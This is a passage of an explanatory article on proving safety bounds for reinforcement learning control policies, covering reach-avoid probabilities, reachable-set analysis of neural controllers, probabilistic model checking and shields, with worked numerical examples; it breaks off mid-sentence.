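# Verifying reinforcement learning policies with continuous states, continuous actions and random dynamics

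## What is verified, and the gap claimed in 2021

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step it observes the environment's state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over time it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule (often a neural network) that chooses an action in each state. Researchers would like to use such policies in cars, aircraft and power grids, where even a rare mistake can do serious damage. Test runs can reveal mistakes but cannot prove that a policy will never make one.

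Verification uses proof instead of test runs to show that a system meets a requirement. A common requirement is that the system reach a target set of states without first entering an unsafe set. For example, a drone should reach its landing pad without touching a building. If gusts of wind push the drone about at random, a proof can bound the probability of success but cannot guarantee success on every flight.

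Many methods for computing such bounds first simplify the system by assuming either that it has finitely many states and actions or that nothing in it happens at random. A drone in wind satisfies neither assumption, since its position and thrust vary continuously and the gusts are unpredictable. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the recent reinforcement learning work they compared with their own could not handle continuous states and actions together with random dynamics. Whether that gap was real, and whether anyone has since closed it, depends on what a method verifies, for which systems, and with what kind of guarantee.

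### States, actions and the transition kernel

The standard model of such a system is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the continuous case, the state x and the action u are lists of real numbers, such as positions and velocities for x and forces for u. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) defines an MDP as a set of states, a closed and bounded set of actions, and a transition kernel T. For any state x, action u and region A of the state space, T(A | x, u) is the probability that the next state lies in A. The kernel assigns probabilities to regions because, under continuous noise, each point has probability zero.

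An MDP for reinforcement learning normally also has a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The requirement above uses neither. The probability of reaching the target safely depends on the kernel, the policy and the two sets, so a policy that earns a high reward may still have a low probability of meeting the requirement.

Once the policy π is fixed, the action in state x is π(x), and the next state falls in A with probability T(A | x, π(x)). The policy and environment form a closed loop, a single random system that evolves without further input. This system is a Markov process, meaning that its future depends on its present state and not on how it got there. *Probabilistic Reachability and Safety for Controlled Discrete Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Abate, Prandini and colleagues, 2008) sets this out for a wider class of models, whose states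 have a discrete part as well as a continuous one. In its heating example, the discrete part records which room the heater is warming and the continuous part records the temperature of every room. The kernel T, the policy and the starting state together determine one probability distribution over the system's trajectories.

A system with one state variable, x, and one action, u, is enough to show the calculations. The next state is x + u + w, where w is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2, independent at each step. The policy is u = −0.5x, so the closed loop moves from x to 0.5x + w. The system starts in |x| ≤ 0.4. The target is |x| ≤ 0.3 and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 1.

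From x = 0.4, the next state has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.2. The upper edge of the target lies half a standard deviation above that mean, and the lower edge two and a half standard deviations below it. The probability of hitting the target in one step is therefore Φ(0.5) − Φ(−2.5), or about 0.685, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. From x = 0.8, the next state has mean 0.4. The unsafe set begins three standard deviations above that mean and seven below it, so the probability of entering it in one step is about 0.00135.

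The noise in this example belongs to the environment, but it could also be in the policy. If the environment were the deterministic rule x + u, and the policy chose u = −0.5x + w, the closed loop would be the same, and so would every probability that follows from it. The distinction still matters because a designer can remove noise from the policy but not wind gusts from the environment. It also matters when reading the literature. In *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, the journal version of their paper, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023) describe work by Lechner and colleagues in which the environment is known and deterministic and the policy is a Bayesian neural network, i.e., a network with a probability distribution over its weights in place of fixed weights.

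Randomness can also come from how the policy's actions are executed. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) take a deterministic policy and a deterministic environment, and add faults that, with some probability, make an action fail to execute or execute twice. Each state then has only finitely many possible successors. Gaussian noise, by contrast, spreads the next state over a continuum, which changes the mathematics considerably.

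### The reach-avoid probability

The reach-avoid probability is the probability that a trajectory reaches the target set within a given number of steps, called the horizon, without being in the unsafe set at any earlier step. A trajectory that starts in the target set succeeds immediately.

Kariotoglou and colleagues rewrite this probability as the expected value of a sum over time steps. The term for step j is a product that equals 1 if the trajectory is in the target at step j and was outside both sets at every earlier step, and 0 otherwise. Since a trajectory can arrive for the first time only once, the sum is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other, so its expected value is the reach-avoid probability. The usual objective in reinforcement learning is a plain sum of rewards, without such products. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014) point out in *Sampling-based Approximations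 with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* that most of the theory of dynamic programming (solving multi-step problems backwards from the last step) concerns additive objectives, so its results need reworking before they apply here.

The recursion itself is short. Write Vₖ(x) for the reach-avoid probability from state x with k steps left. With no steps left, V₀(x) is 1 if x is in the target and 0 everywhere else. With one more step available:

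- Vₖ₊₁(x) = 1 if x is in the target;
- Vₖ₊₁(x) = 0 if x is in the unsafe set;
- Vₖ₊₁(x) = ∫ Vₖ(y) T(dy | x, π(x)) for every other x.

The first two lines restate the definition. The third covers a state x outside both sets. From x, the trajectory succeeds within k + 1 steps exactly when its continuation from the next state y succeeds within k steps. Because the process is Markov, the probability of that, given y, is Vₖ(y), regardless of earlier states. Averaging Vₖ(y) over all possible next states, weighted by the kernel, gives the integral. The calculation works backwards from the end of the horizon, and after N rounds it gives the reach-avoid probability for horizon N from every state.

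In the running example, V₁(0.4) is the 0.685 found above. With two steps, the system can still reach the target on its second move if its first ends in the band between the target and the unsafe set, where 0.3 < |x| < 1. The probability of this is about 0.315. From the band, the probability of hitting the target on the next move ranges from about 0.76 beside the target to about 0.16 beside the unsafe set. Integrating numerically over the band gives a probability of about 0.207 that the system first reaches the target on its second move, so V₂(0.4) is about 0.685 + 0.207 = 0.892.

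### Verification, synthesis and kinds of guarantee

The recursion above verifies a given policy, whereas synthesis constructs a policy that meets a specification. For synthesis, the third line replaces the integral for the action π(x) with the largest value of that integral over all available actions. From x = 0.4 with one step left, the best action is u = −0.4, which centres the next state on zero and hits the target with probability 0.866 instead of 0.685. Haesaert and colleagues state the two recursions side by side, and Wicker and colleagues also treat verification and synthesis as separate problems.

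Kariotoglou and colleagues compute upper bounds on the best reach-avoid probability that any policy could achieve. Such a bound can show that no policy can achieve a required probability, but it can't show that a particular policy does. To approve a policy, an engineer needs a lower bound on its reach-avoid probability. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) defines the verification problem as deciding whether that probability is at least a given threshold for every starting state. A lower bound on the value function that meets the threshold at every starting state proves that it is.

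A bound on a probability is sound if it is proved to hold for every state it covers. In the running example, 0.685 is a sound lower bound for all starts |x| ≤ 0.4 and every horizon of one step or more. Starts inside the target already have probability 1. For the others, the chance of hitting the target in one step falls as |x| grows, so |x| = 0.4 is the worst case. Further steps cannot lower the probability of success.

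Sound bounds are often loose. In the two-step problem, replacing every value in the band with the smallest one, about 0.159, gives a lower bound of 0.685 + 0.315 × 0.159 = 0.735 from x = 0.4. This is well below the true value of 0.892, but the bound is certain to hold and doesn't require computing the integral.

An estimate, by contrast, comes from simulating the closed loop many times and counting successes. The fraction of successes is usually close to the true probability, but it may be above or below it. Wicker and colleagues report both an estimate and a proved lower bound for the same policies. For a simulated hovercraft, all 100 test runs succeeded, while the lower bound over the same starting region averaged 0.668. These figures are compatible because the proof is conservative. The 100 successes also don't rule out occasional failures, since a system that fails on 2% of runs would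 still succeed 100 times in a row about 13% of the time.

Haesaert and colleagues compare two kinds of approximation scheme. The first has an error limit that always holds. The second draws random samples and has an error limit that holds with a confidence the user chooses, say 99%, which places it between proof and simulation. In their comparison, the sampled limits are generally tighter. However, in the remaining 1% of cases the limit may be wrong, and nothing in the output would show it. This guarantee is much better than a bare estimate, but it is not sound in the strict sense.

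### The claim of 2021

In the related-work section of their 2021 paper, Wicker and colleagues cite three works that verify or synthesise reinforcement learning policies against reachability requirements, and claim that none of them "support both continuous state-action spaces and probabilistic models". Their own method supports both, and computes lower bounds when a Bayesian neural network has learned the dynamics from data.

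None of the three works covers this combination. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) allows continuous states and actions, but its robot follows deterministic linear dynamics. Its network is also of the kind that imitates an expert, so it is arguably not a reinforcement learning policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) computes probabilities, but on finite models. Bacci and Parker come closest, with continuous states and randomness, but their policy chooses from a finite list of actions.

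Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) present a method for synthesising policies that allows continuous actions. It is model-free, meaning that it learns from experience without a model of the transition kernel. The objection to it is that its guarantees are asymptotic. They describe what learning tends towards as training continues without limit, but give no figure for the policy that exists when training stops.

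In the 2023 journal version, Wicker and colleagues repeat the claim in the same words but add that Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate extended the approach to continuous states and actions in 2020. This weakens the claim somewhat. If that method already handled continuous states and actions in reinforcement learning, the remaining objection is about the kind of guarantee rather than the kind of system.

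To see where each work stands, it helps to cross finite or continuous spaces with deterministic or random transitions.

| States and actions | Transitions | What verification has to compute | Work in the 2021 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | Deterministic | A path through a graph; the answer is yes or no | None |
| Finite | Random | A table of probabilities, one for each state | Könighofer and colleagues |
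| Continuous | Deterministic | The set of states that the system can reach; the answer is yes or no | Sun and colleagues |
| Continuous | Random | A function over infinitely many states | Wicker and colleagues |

As Abate and colleagues observe, reachability in a deterministic system is a yes-or-no question, and it becomes a question about probability only when transitions are random. Much of the work falls in the second and third rows of the table because each simplification removes one source of difficulty. With finitely many states, the integral in the recursion becomes a finite sum and the value function becomes a list of numbers, which a computer can work out step by step. With deterministic transitions there is no integral, and it is enough to track which states are possible. States and actions need to be classified separately, since some work falls between rows. Bacci and Parker's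 does, as does that of Haesaert and colleagues, which has continuous states and a general kernel but finitely many actions.

Some work from before 2021 already belongs in the fourth row. The models of Abate and colleagues and of Kariotoglou and colleagues have continuous states and random transitions, and they allow continuous actions. Both come from control theory, and both are used to compute policies from the recursion instead of checking a trained neural network. On a generous reading, the row also includes earlier work in reinforcement learning. The 2021 paper mentions safety guarantees for reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes, another kind of probabilistic model fitted to data. They are dismissed there because they do not carry over to Bayesian neural networks, which is a different objection from the one about continuous spaces.

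Read strictly, the sentence from 2021 is only about three papers, and it is correct about them. It would need more conditions to be true of the whole field. Few methods seem to give a sound bound for a neural policy from reinforcement learning when states and actions are continuous and transitions are random. If a method is claimed to do all this, it also matters in practice how large a system it can handle.

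### Why the continuous, random case is hard

The integral in the recursion rarely has a closed form. In the running example, the one-step probability is a difference of two values of Φ, which any statistics library can compute. The two-step probability requires integrating that difference against a Gaussian density over a band with two parts, and each further step integrates the result of the previous one. If a Bayesian neural network replaces the rule x + u + w, even the first step is difficult, because the kernel is itself an integral over all the network's weights. Wicker and colleagues note that this integral is generally intractable.

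Numerical integration avoids the problem at one state, but the guarantee has to hold at infinitely many. We can't infer anything about x = 0.39 from a value computed at x = 0.4 without a further argument. In the running example, the argument was that the probability falls steadily as |x| grows. Such regularity can't be assumed for a neural policy, because a small change in the state may lead to a very different action. In Bacci and Parker's model, for example, which has finitely many successors, a finite calculation would give the exact failure probability for any single starting state. They need an approximation because they want an answer for a whole region of starting states.

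Dividing the space into small regions is the obvious remedy. *Upper bounds for the reach-avoid probability via robust optimization* (2015) calls a grid over states and actions the only established way to approximate the recursion. If the state has n dimensions and the grid divides each into m intervals, there are mⁿ regions to process at every time step. With 100 intervals per dimension, the running example has 100 regions, and a vehicle with two position and two velocity coordinates has 100 million.

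Synthesis also requires finding the best action in each region, a non-convex problem in which several separate actions may each be better than those near them. If an obstacle is straight ahead, for example, steering left and steering right may be equally good, while their average leads into the obstacle. A search that improves the action in small steps can therefore stop at an inferior one. To address this, Wicker and colleagues also divide the action space and try one action from each part. With c action dimensions and t parts in each, this multiplies the work by tᶜ. Verifying a given policy avoids this extra work, but it must still account for every action the policy may choose within a region.

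### The state of the field in 2026

Researchers still treat continuous, random systems as marginal when they describe the subject. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) defines an MDP as having finite state and action spaces. The definition is only weak evidence, because it partly follows textbook convention, and the survey's own test problems include CartPole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, where the positions and speeds vary continuously.

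Marzari and colleagues distinguish step-wise verification, which asks whether the policy could choose a bad action for some input in a given range, from multi-step verification, which asks what happens as the policy and environment interact over time. Verifying reach-avoid probabilities is a multi-step problem. Only three of the methods in the survey's main table are multi-step, and the rest are step-wise. The survey's benchmark experiments are mainly open-loop, meaning they test how the policy responds to noisy inputs without running the environment forward, and the policies choose from a finite list of actions.

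The survey warns that a policy can be robust at every step and still reach an unsafe state, because small errors accumulate over a long run. Step-wise results therefore cannot replace multi-step verification. The survey finds no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, which it attributes to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time. As a result, papers on the continuous, random case mostly use their own test systems, and their probability bounds are seldom directly comparable.

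## Deterministic models: propagating sets of states

In a deterministic closed loop, each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory, and verification means proving that all these trajectories succeed. Reachability analysis does this by moving whole sets of states through the loop instead of one state at a time.

Write R₀ for the set of starting states and f(x, u) for the state that follows x under action u. The reachable set one step after Rₜ is

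Rₜ₊₁ = { f(x, π(x)) : x in Rₜ }.

Each step first bounds the actions that the policy can choose on Rₜ, then pushes the states and actions through the dynamics. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) count a policy as verified if the set after N steps lies inside the target and none of the sets overlaps the unsafe set. This is a little stricter than the reach-avoid requirement defined earlier, because every trajectory has to be in the target at the same final step.

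Computing the exact sets is intractable for a neural policy, so verifiers usually compute an over-approximation, a larger set with a simple shape (often a box) that is guaranteed to contain the true set. If the larger set doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does the true set, and the proof is sound. If the larger set does overlap the unsafe set, the policy may be unsafe or the approximation may be too loose, and we can't tell which from the calculation.

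### Bounding a small network by hand

Most networks in this literature use the ReLU function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Two ReLU neurons are enough to represent the policy of the running example, u = −0.5x. The neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output is u = −0.5a + 0.5b. If x is positive, a = x and b = 0; if x is negative, a = 0 and b = −x. Both cases give u = −0.5x. Without the noise, the next state is x + u = 0.5x, so the starting set |x| ≤ 0.4 shrinks to |x| ≤ 0.2 after one step.

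Bound propagation must derive this from the network's weights, layer by layer. The crudest version passes intervals forward. If x lies in [−0.4, 0.4], then a and b each lie in [0, 0.4]. The action is lowest when a = 0.4 and b = 0, and highest when a = 0 and b = 0.4, so u lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. This range is exact. The next step adds the interval for u to the interval for x, which gives [−0.6, 0.6]. This is three times as wide as the true range, because the calculation allows x = 0.4 to occur together with u = 0.2, although the policy outputs u = −0.2 when x = 0.4.

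A better version keeps track of how the action depends on the state. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines. On [−0.4, 0.4], ReLU(x) is never below 0.5x and never above 0.5x + 0.2, and ReLU(−x) is never below −0.5x and never above −0.5x + 0.2. To bound u from above, take the lower line for a, which has a negative weight, and the upper line for b, which has a positive one:

u ≤ −0.5(0.5x) + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.2) = −0.5x + 0.1.

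The same reasoning gives the lower bound u ≥ −0.5x − 0.1. Adding x to both bounds puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.1 and 0.5x + 0.1, which is within [−0.3, 0.3] for every x in the starting set. This interval is still wider than the true one, [−0.2, 0.2], but it fits inside the target, |x| ≤ 0.3, which proves that every starting state reaches the target in one step.

Everett and colleagues do the same at scale. They use CROWN, a bound-propagation algorithm published in 2018, to compute a pair of linear bounds on the policy, and substitute these into linear dynamics. They then find the largest and smallest values of each coordinate of the next state over the current set. This is a linear program, but when the current set is a box it has a closed-form solution, which makes the computation more than ten times faster without loosening the bounds.

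### Growth over the horizon, and splitting

Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the errors compound. In the example, the true set halves at every step. The half-width of the set computed with straight lines shrinks by a factor of only 0.75 per step, and that of the set computed with separate intervals grows by a factor of 1.5.

| Steps | True half-width | Straight-line bounds | Separate intervals |
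|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.169 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.0125 | 0.095 | 3.04 |

By the third step the separate intervals overlap the unsafe set, |x| ≥ 1, so the method can no longer prove that the system is safe, even though it heads straight for zero. The straight-line bounds shrink, but after five steps they are more than seven times too wide. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues also describe a main limitation of this approach as becoming more conservative as the horizon grows.

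The remedy is to split the starting set, propagate each piece separately and take the union of the results. If we cut [−0.4, 0.4] at zero, a is always x and b is always zero on the right-hand piece, so there is no kink to approximate and the straight-line method is exact. The piece maps to [0, 0.2] and never crosses zero, so the method remains exact at every later step. Splitting also tightens the bounds from the separate-interval method, but slowly. The half-width after one step falls from 0.6 to 0.4 with two pieces, 0.3 with four and 0.25 with eight.

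A larger network has a kink for every neuron, which is too many to cut along them all. The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the dimension, as it does for a grid. Marzari and colleagues point out that splitting needs exponentially many verification calls in the worst case, which reflects the NP-hardness of exactly verifying ReLU networks.

It helps to split only where splitting improves the bounds. Everett and colleagues describe a procedure that simulates a sample of trajectories, then repeatedly halves the piece whose computed set extends furthest beyond the simulated states. The simulations are used only to choose which piece to split, and every piece still goes through the bounding step, so the result remains sound even if the sample misses some reachable states.

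### How tight, how fast and how large

The main experiment of Everett and colleagues uses a double integrator, a system whose state is a position and a velocity and whose action is an acceleration. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each, trained to imitate an optimising planner on 2,420 examples. The analysis would be the same for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They ran six methods over five steps. The error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around simulated states, minus one.

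| Method | Policy and dynamics analysed | Time (seconds) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL-CROWN | Separately | 0.023 | 654,556 |
| CL-SG-IBP | Separately | 0.888 | 70,218 |
| Reach-SDP | Together | 42.57 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 pieces | Together | 670.26 | 12 |
| Reach-LP | Together | 0.017 | 1,590 |
| Reach-LP, 16 pieces | Together | 0.263 | 34 |

Reach-LP is the paper's own method, and Reach-SDP is an earlier one that solves a kind of optimisation problem that takes more computation. The errors in two of the rows are enormous because those calculations, like the separate intervals above, allow any action in the policy's range to occur in any state. Reach-LP on its own is looser than Reach-SDP but much faster. When the starting set is split into 16 pieces, Reach-LP becomes tighter than Reach-SDP and is still about 160 times faster. Even so, an error of 34 means that the computed set has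 35 times the area of the box around the simulated states. The simulations may have missed part of the true set, so the real excess is probably somewhat smaller.

Speed matters more as networks get deeper. With ten hidden layers of five neurons, Reach-SDP took over 800 seconds and Reach-LP less than one.

The difficulty of the analysis depends heavily on the dynamics, so the number of dimensions is a poor guide by itself. For a model of part of the International Space Station, with 270 state variables and three actions, the analysis took about 25 seconds. That model is linear, so only the policy needs approximating. A Duffing oscillator has only two state variables, but its equations contain a cubic term that also needs approximating, so the computed sets were relatively loose. The number of dimensions does limit splitting, because halving each of 270 dimensions would produce 2²⁷⁰ pieces.

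Everett and colleagues also work backwards from a given target to find states from which the policy is certain to reach it. A ReLU network can't simply be inverted, because an output of zero could have come from any negative input. They first ignore the policy and compute a box containing all the states from which some permitted action would reach the target. They then divide the box into cells, bound the policy's actions on each cell, and keep the states from which every action within the bounds leads to the target. This under-approximates the true set, as soundness requires here, because the dangerous error would be to include a state from which the policy might miss the target.

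### Searching a graph of regions

Sun and colleagues, whose work is one of the three that Wicker and colleagues cite in their claim, also work backwards, but on a finite graph. Their robot moves in a plane among obstacles with straight edges, and its policy receives only the readings of a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in fixed directions. The readings complicate the analysis because they change smoothly while a beam slides along one wall but jump when it passes a corner.

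Sun and colleagues first remove the jumps by drawing lines from every corner in the directions opposite to the beams. The lines cut the floor into regions. Inside each region, each beam always hits the same edge, so each reading is a linear function of position plus a constant. The regions, combined with small cubes for any other state variables such as velocity, become the nodes of the graph.

The graph starts with an edge from every node to every other. For each edge, a solver searches for a state in the first region from which the policy would take the robot into the second. Every ReLU neuron is either on or off, and once that pattern is fixed, the policy, the readings and the dynamics are linear. The solver can therefore search over patterns and check each with convex optimisation. If no pattern allows the move, the algorithm deletes the edge. It then marks every node that touches an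 obstacle or a wall as unsafe, adds every node with an edge into an unsafe one, and repeats the last step until it finds no more. Any trajectory that starts in the remaining regions stays safe for ever.

This infinite horizon is an advantage over a forward calculation that stops after N steps, but the method is imprecise in a different way. It rejects a whole region if any state in it is bad. The graph may also contain paths that no trajectory follows, because the states in region B that the robot can reach from region A may not be the ones from which it can go on to C.

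Sun and colleagues give timings for the separate stages, though not for a complete run. Dividing the floor into 142,487 regions took only 87 seconds, with 12 corners and 298 beams. Analysing the network can take much longer. In one region, a network with 32 neurons in a single hidden layer allowed only 11 on-off patterns out of about 4.3 billion, and finding them took under three seconds. The same task took about three and a half hours with 182 neurons in two hidden layers, and about as long with 62 neurons in three. This preparation saves time later because the solver can reuse what it has ruled out. For a two-layer network with 82 neurons, checking one edge took 2.6 seconds with the preparation, but the solver reached its one-hour limit without it.

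The number of edges is the bottleneck. The smallest floor plan in the tests, with 111 regions, has 12,321 ordered pairs, and checking them all at 2.6 seconds each would take about nine hours. The largest has more than 20 billion pairs. Sun and colleagues reduce the work by first testing whether the robot can reach any of a group of regions from a given region, which often rules out many edges at once. They acknowledge that the method may still need a very large number of network analyses.

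### Training a policy to be verifiable

The methods so far take the policy as given, but one can also change the policy if the bounds are too loose to prove it safe. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) compute reachable sets at every iteration of training. The bounds from CROWN are differentiable with respect to the policy's weights, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to improve the bounds. The training objective rewards sets that move towards the target and penalises those that overlap obstacles. It also penalises the volume of the sets, which favours policies that a fast, crude verifier can bound tightly.

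Their test of the volume penalty shows that policies can behave similarly but differ in how easy they are to verify. They trained two policies for a unicycle model, a vehicle described by its position and heading, with weights of 4 and 0.05 on the volume term. The simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the computed sets were much tighter for the policy with the larger weight. In a separate test with two obstacles, a policy trained with the penalty reached its target in 24 steps, and the computed sets missed both obstacles. A six-dimensional quadrotor did the same in 20 steps.

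Another term in the objective encourages the sets to settle. In one run, the set at step 23 lay entirely inside the set at step 22. Every state in the earlier set therefore leads back into that set, so a finite calculation proves that the vehicle never leaves it. The guarantee is modest because the set is about 5.5 units long, while the target region it is meant to surround is one unit wide. Training with these penalties may also produce a policy that fails the check. The objective contains no reward from the environment, so this is policy training but not strictly reinforcement learning.

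Specialists compare their tools in a yearly friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) describes the latest round for systems with neural policies, in which entrants ran four tools on 12 benchmark problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) cover the previous round, which had five tools, in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. One of the 2026 tools was CORA, which Everett and colleagues had listed in 2021 among the tools that could not handle neural policies. Support for such policies has become much more common, but the systems have not grown to match. The quadrotor of Chaudhury and colleagues has six state variables, while the space-station model of 2021 has 270. The quadrotor is harder in another respect, because air drag and coupling between the axes make its dynamics nonlinear.

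### Why the method fails under Gaussian noise

A reachable set records which states are possible but not how likely they are. If we put the Gaussian noise w back into the running example, the reachable set after one step is the whole line. It overlaps the unsafe set for every policy and every starting state, so we can no longer use the analysis to tell a good policy from a bad one.

The natural fix is to truncate the noise. Suppose that |w| never exceeds 0.4, which is two standard deviations. If |x| < 0.8, the next state satisfies |0.5x + w| < 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The system starts in |x| ≤ 0.4, so |x| always stays below 0.8 and the system never reaches the unsafe set at 1. The set-based argument works again, as long as no disturbance exceeds this bound.

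Gaussian noise violates that condition with probability 0.0455 at each step, so 50 independent disturbances all satisfy it with probability 0.9545⁵⁰, or about 0.10. The argument covers only trajectories where they all do. Counting every other trajectory as a failure gives an upper bound of about 0.90 on the probability of entering the unsafe set within 50 steps.

The true probability is below 0.001. Once the system has settled, its state is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.231, and the chance that |x| ≥ 1 at any given step is about 0.000015. The first few steps from x = 0.4 are slightly riskier. The chances over all 50 steps add up to less than 0.0008, and the probability of at least one entry cannot exceed that sum.

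The argument still works with a wider cut of |w| ≤ 0.5, where the worst case approaches 1 without reaching it. A disturbance falls outside this cut with probability 0.0124 per step, which improves the bound over 50 steps to about 0.46. With any wider cut, a long run of disturbances at the limit would carry the system into the unsafe set, and the proof fails. The best bound from this method is therefore roughly 600 times the true value. Nearly all the excess comes from trajectories in which one large disturbance occurs harmlessly while the system is near zero.

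Wicker and colleagues also truncate the Gaussian noise, but they account for this in their bound. They keep the central 99% of the noise in each dimension and multiply the bound by 0.99 per dimension at every step. With four state variables, the bound for a starting state ten steps from the target is therefore at most 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, even if nothing else loosens it. Unlike the calculation above, theirs carries probabilities from step to step, whereas a reachable set only includes or excludes each state.

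### When worst-case analysis is the right model

Unlike Gaussian noise, some disturbances are bounded. For example, rounding a sensor reading to the nearest centimetre introduces an error of at most half a centimetre. If w in the running example also had a true limit, of 0.4, the argument above would prove with certainty that the system stays safe forever, which is a stronger guarantee than any bound on a probability.

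Worst-case analysis also requires less information about the noise. Everett and colleagues assume that the noise distributions are unknown and only their limits are known, and they add the most harmful values to the bounds at every step. For a six-dimensional quadrotor with limits on both sensor errors and disturbances to its motion, they computed 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds of flight, in 0.11 seconds. Gupta, in *Safety Verification of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, applies the same idea to reinforcement learning in which the program learns a model of the environment and plans with it. The method gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a set of starting states is safe under bounded noise.

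The analysis also does not require disturbances to be independent. The figure of 0.0008 assumes independence, so a gust of wind that lasts for ten steps would invalidate it. A worst-case proof covers such a gust and every other sequence of disturbances within the limits, including any that an adversary might choose. Bounded disturbances are therefore often the better model for rounding errors, manufacturing tolerances, deliberate interference, or noise whose distribution nobody has measured.

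Bounding disturbances works poorly when the limit must be very wide to hold. If disturbances in the running example could reach 0.6 but almost never exceeded 0.3, the worst case would still enter the unsafe set, and the analysis would reject a policy that hardly ever fails. Proving that the system reaches a target is harder still. Even with the limit at 0.4, a disturbance of +0.4 at every step would keep a system that starts at x = 0.4 outside the target forever, so no worst-case proof of arrival exists. Under the Gaussian noise of the original example, the same system reaches the target within two steps with probability 0.892.

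## Finite models: probabilistic model checking and shields

Reachable sets discard probabilities in order to keep continuous states. Finite models make the opposite trade. If an environment has finitely many states and actions, its transition kernel is a table that lists, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state s′. The integral in the recursion becomes a sum:

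V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), added up over all next states s′.

With an infinite horizon, the number of steps left no longer matters, so the same V appears on both sides. This gives one linear equation for each state outside the target and unsafe sets.

Suppose that at each step a system moves to the target with probability 0.6, stays where it is with probability 0.3, and enters the unsafe set with probability 0.1. Let p be its reach-avoid probability. If the system stays where it is, its reach-avoid probability is still p, so p = 0.6 + 0.3p. This gives p = 0.6/0.7, which is about 0.857. The fraction is exact for an infinite horizon, whereas the continuous running example needed numerical integration even for two steps.

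The equations can have more than one solution. A non-target state that always returns to itself has the equation p = p, which any number satisfies, but the correct value is 0 because the system never reaches the target. The usual remedy is to search the transition graph first and assign 0 to every state with no path to the target.

### How a model checker computes the answer

A probabilistic model checker is a program that sets up and solves these equations. PRISM and Storm are two of the best known, and PRISM is also a language for describing the models. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three stages: building the table of states and transitions from a short description, solving the equations, and, optionally, extracting further information such as the best policy.

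Users write requirements in a formal language, often probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). PCTL's "until" operator expresses the reach-avoid requirement directly. For example, a PCTL formula can require that, with probability at least 0.99, a robot avoid collisions until it reaches its goal.

For large systems of equations, model checkers usually use value iteration, which repeats the backwards recursion until the values settle. In the small case above, the estimates of p are 0, 0.6, 0.78, 0.834, 0.850 and 0.855, and each round removes 70% of the remaining error. For synthesis, the model checker keeps the largest value over the available actions in each round. To find the lowest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state, it treats the unsafe set as the target and keeps the smallest value instead.

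The iteration can stop too early. Suppose that at each step the system stays put with probability 0.999, reaches the target with probability 0.0006 and fails with probability 0.0004. The probability of eventually reaching the target is 0.6, but the first round raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.0006. A program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 would stop there, with an estimate 1,000 times too small. Running a second iteration downwards from 1 avoids this error, because the true value always lies between the two estimates and the program can continue until they are nearly equal.

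Each round uses every transition once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the table. The number of rounds depends on how quickly the system reaches a state where the outcome is decided. In practice the number of states is usually the main obstacle, because it multiplies with every variable added to the model. Volk and colleagues use a children's board game in which players pick fruit before a raven arrives. A small version, with two kinds of fruit and two pieces of each, has 90 states. The full game, with four kinds and four pieces of each, has about 22,500. The user also has to keep the model finite, since a counter without an upper limit would make the program generate new states forever.

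### Shields: blocking risky actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), the second of the three works in the 2021 comparison, applies these calculations during training. Wicker and colleagues list it under Könighofer's name, although Jansen is the first author. A learning program must try unfamiliar actions, some of which are dangerous. A shield is a filter that blocks dangerous actions before they take effect. Earlier shields blocked every action that could ever lead to an unsafe state, which in a random environment may be every action.

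One of their two test cases is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They count how often a ghost takes each turn, given the player's distance and direction, and convert the counts into probabilities. They use these to build an MDP in which each state records the positions of the player and ghosts and whose turn it is to move. The dots affect the score but not the danger, and each dot would double the number of states, so they leave the dots out. For the classic maze, this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹².

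The risk of an action is the probability of being caught within the next ten steps, provided that the player makes the safest possible moves afterwards. The shield compares this risk with that of the safest action in the same state. It allows an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

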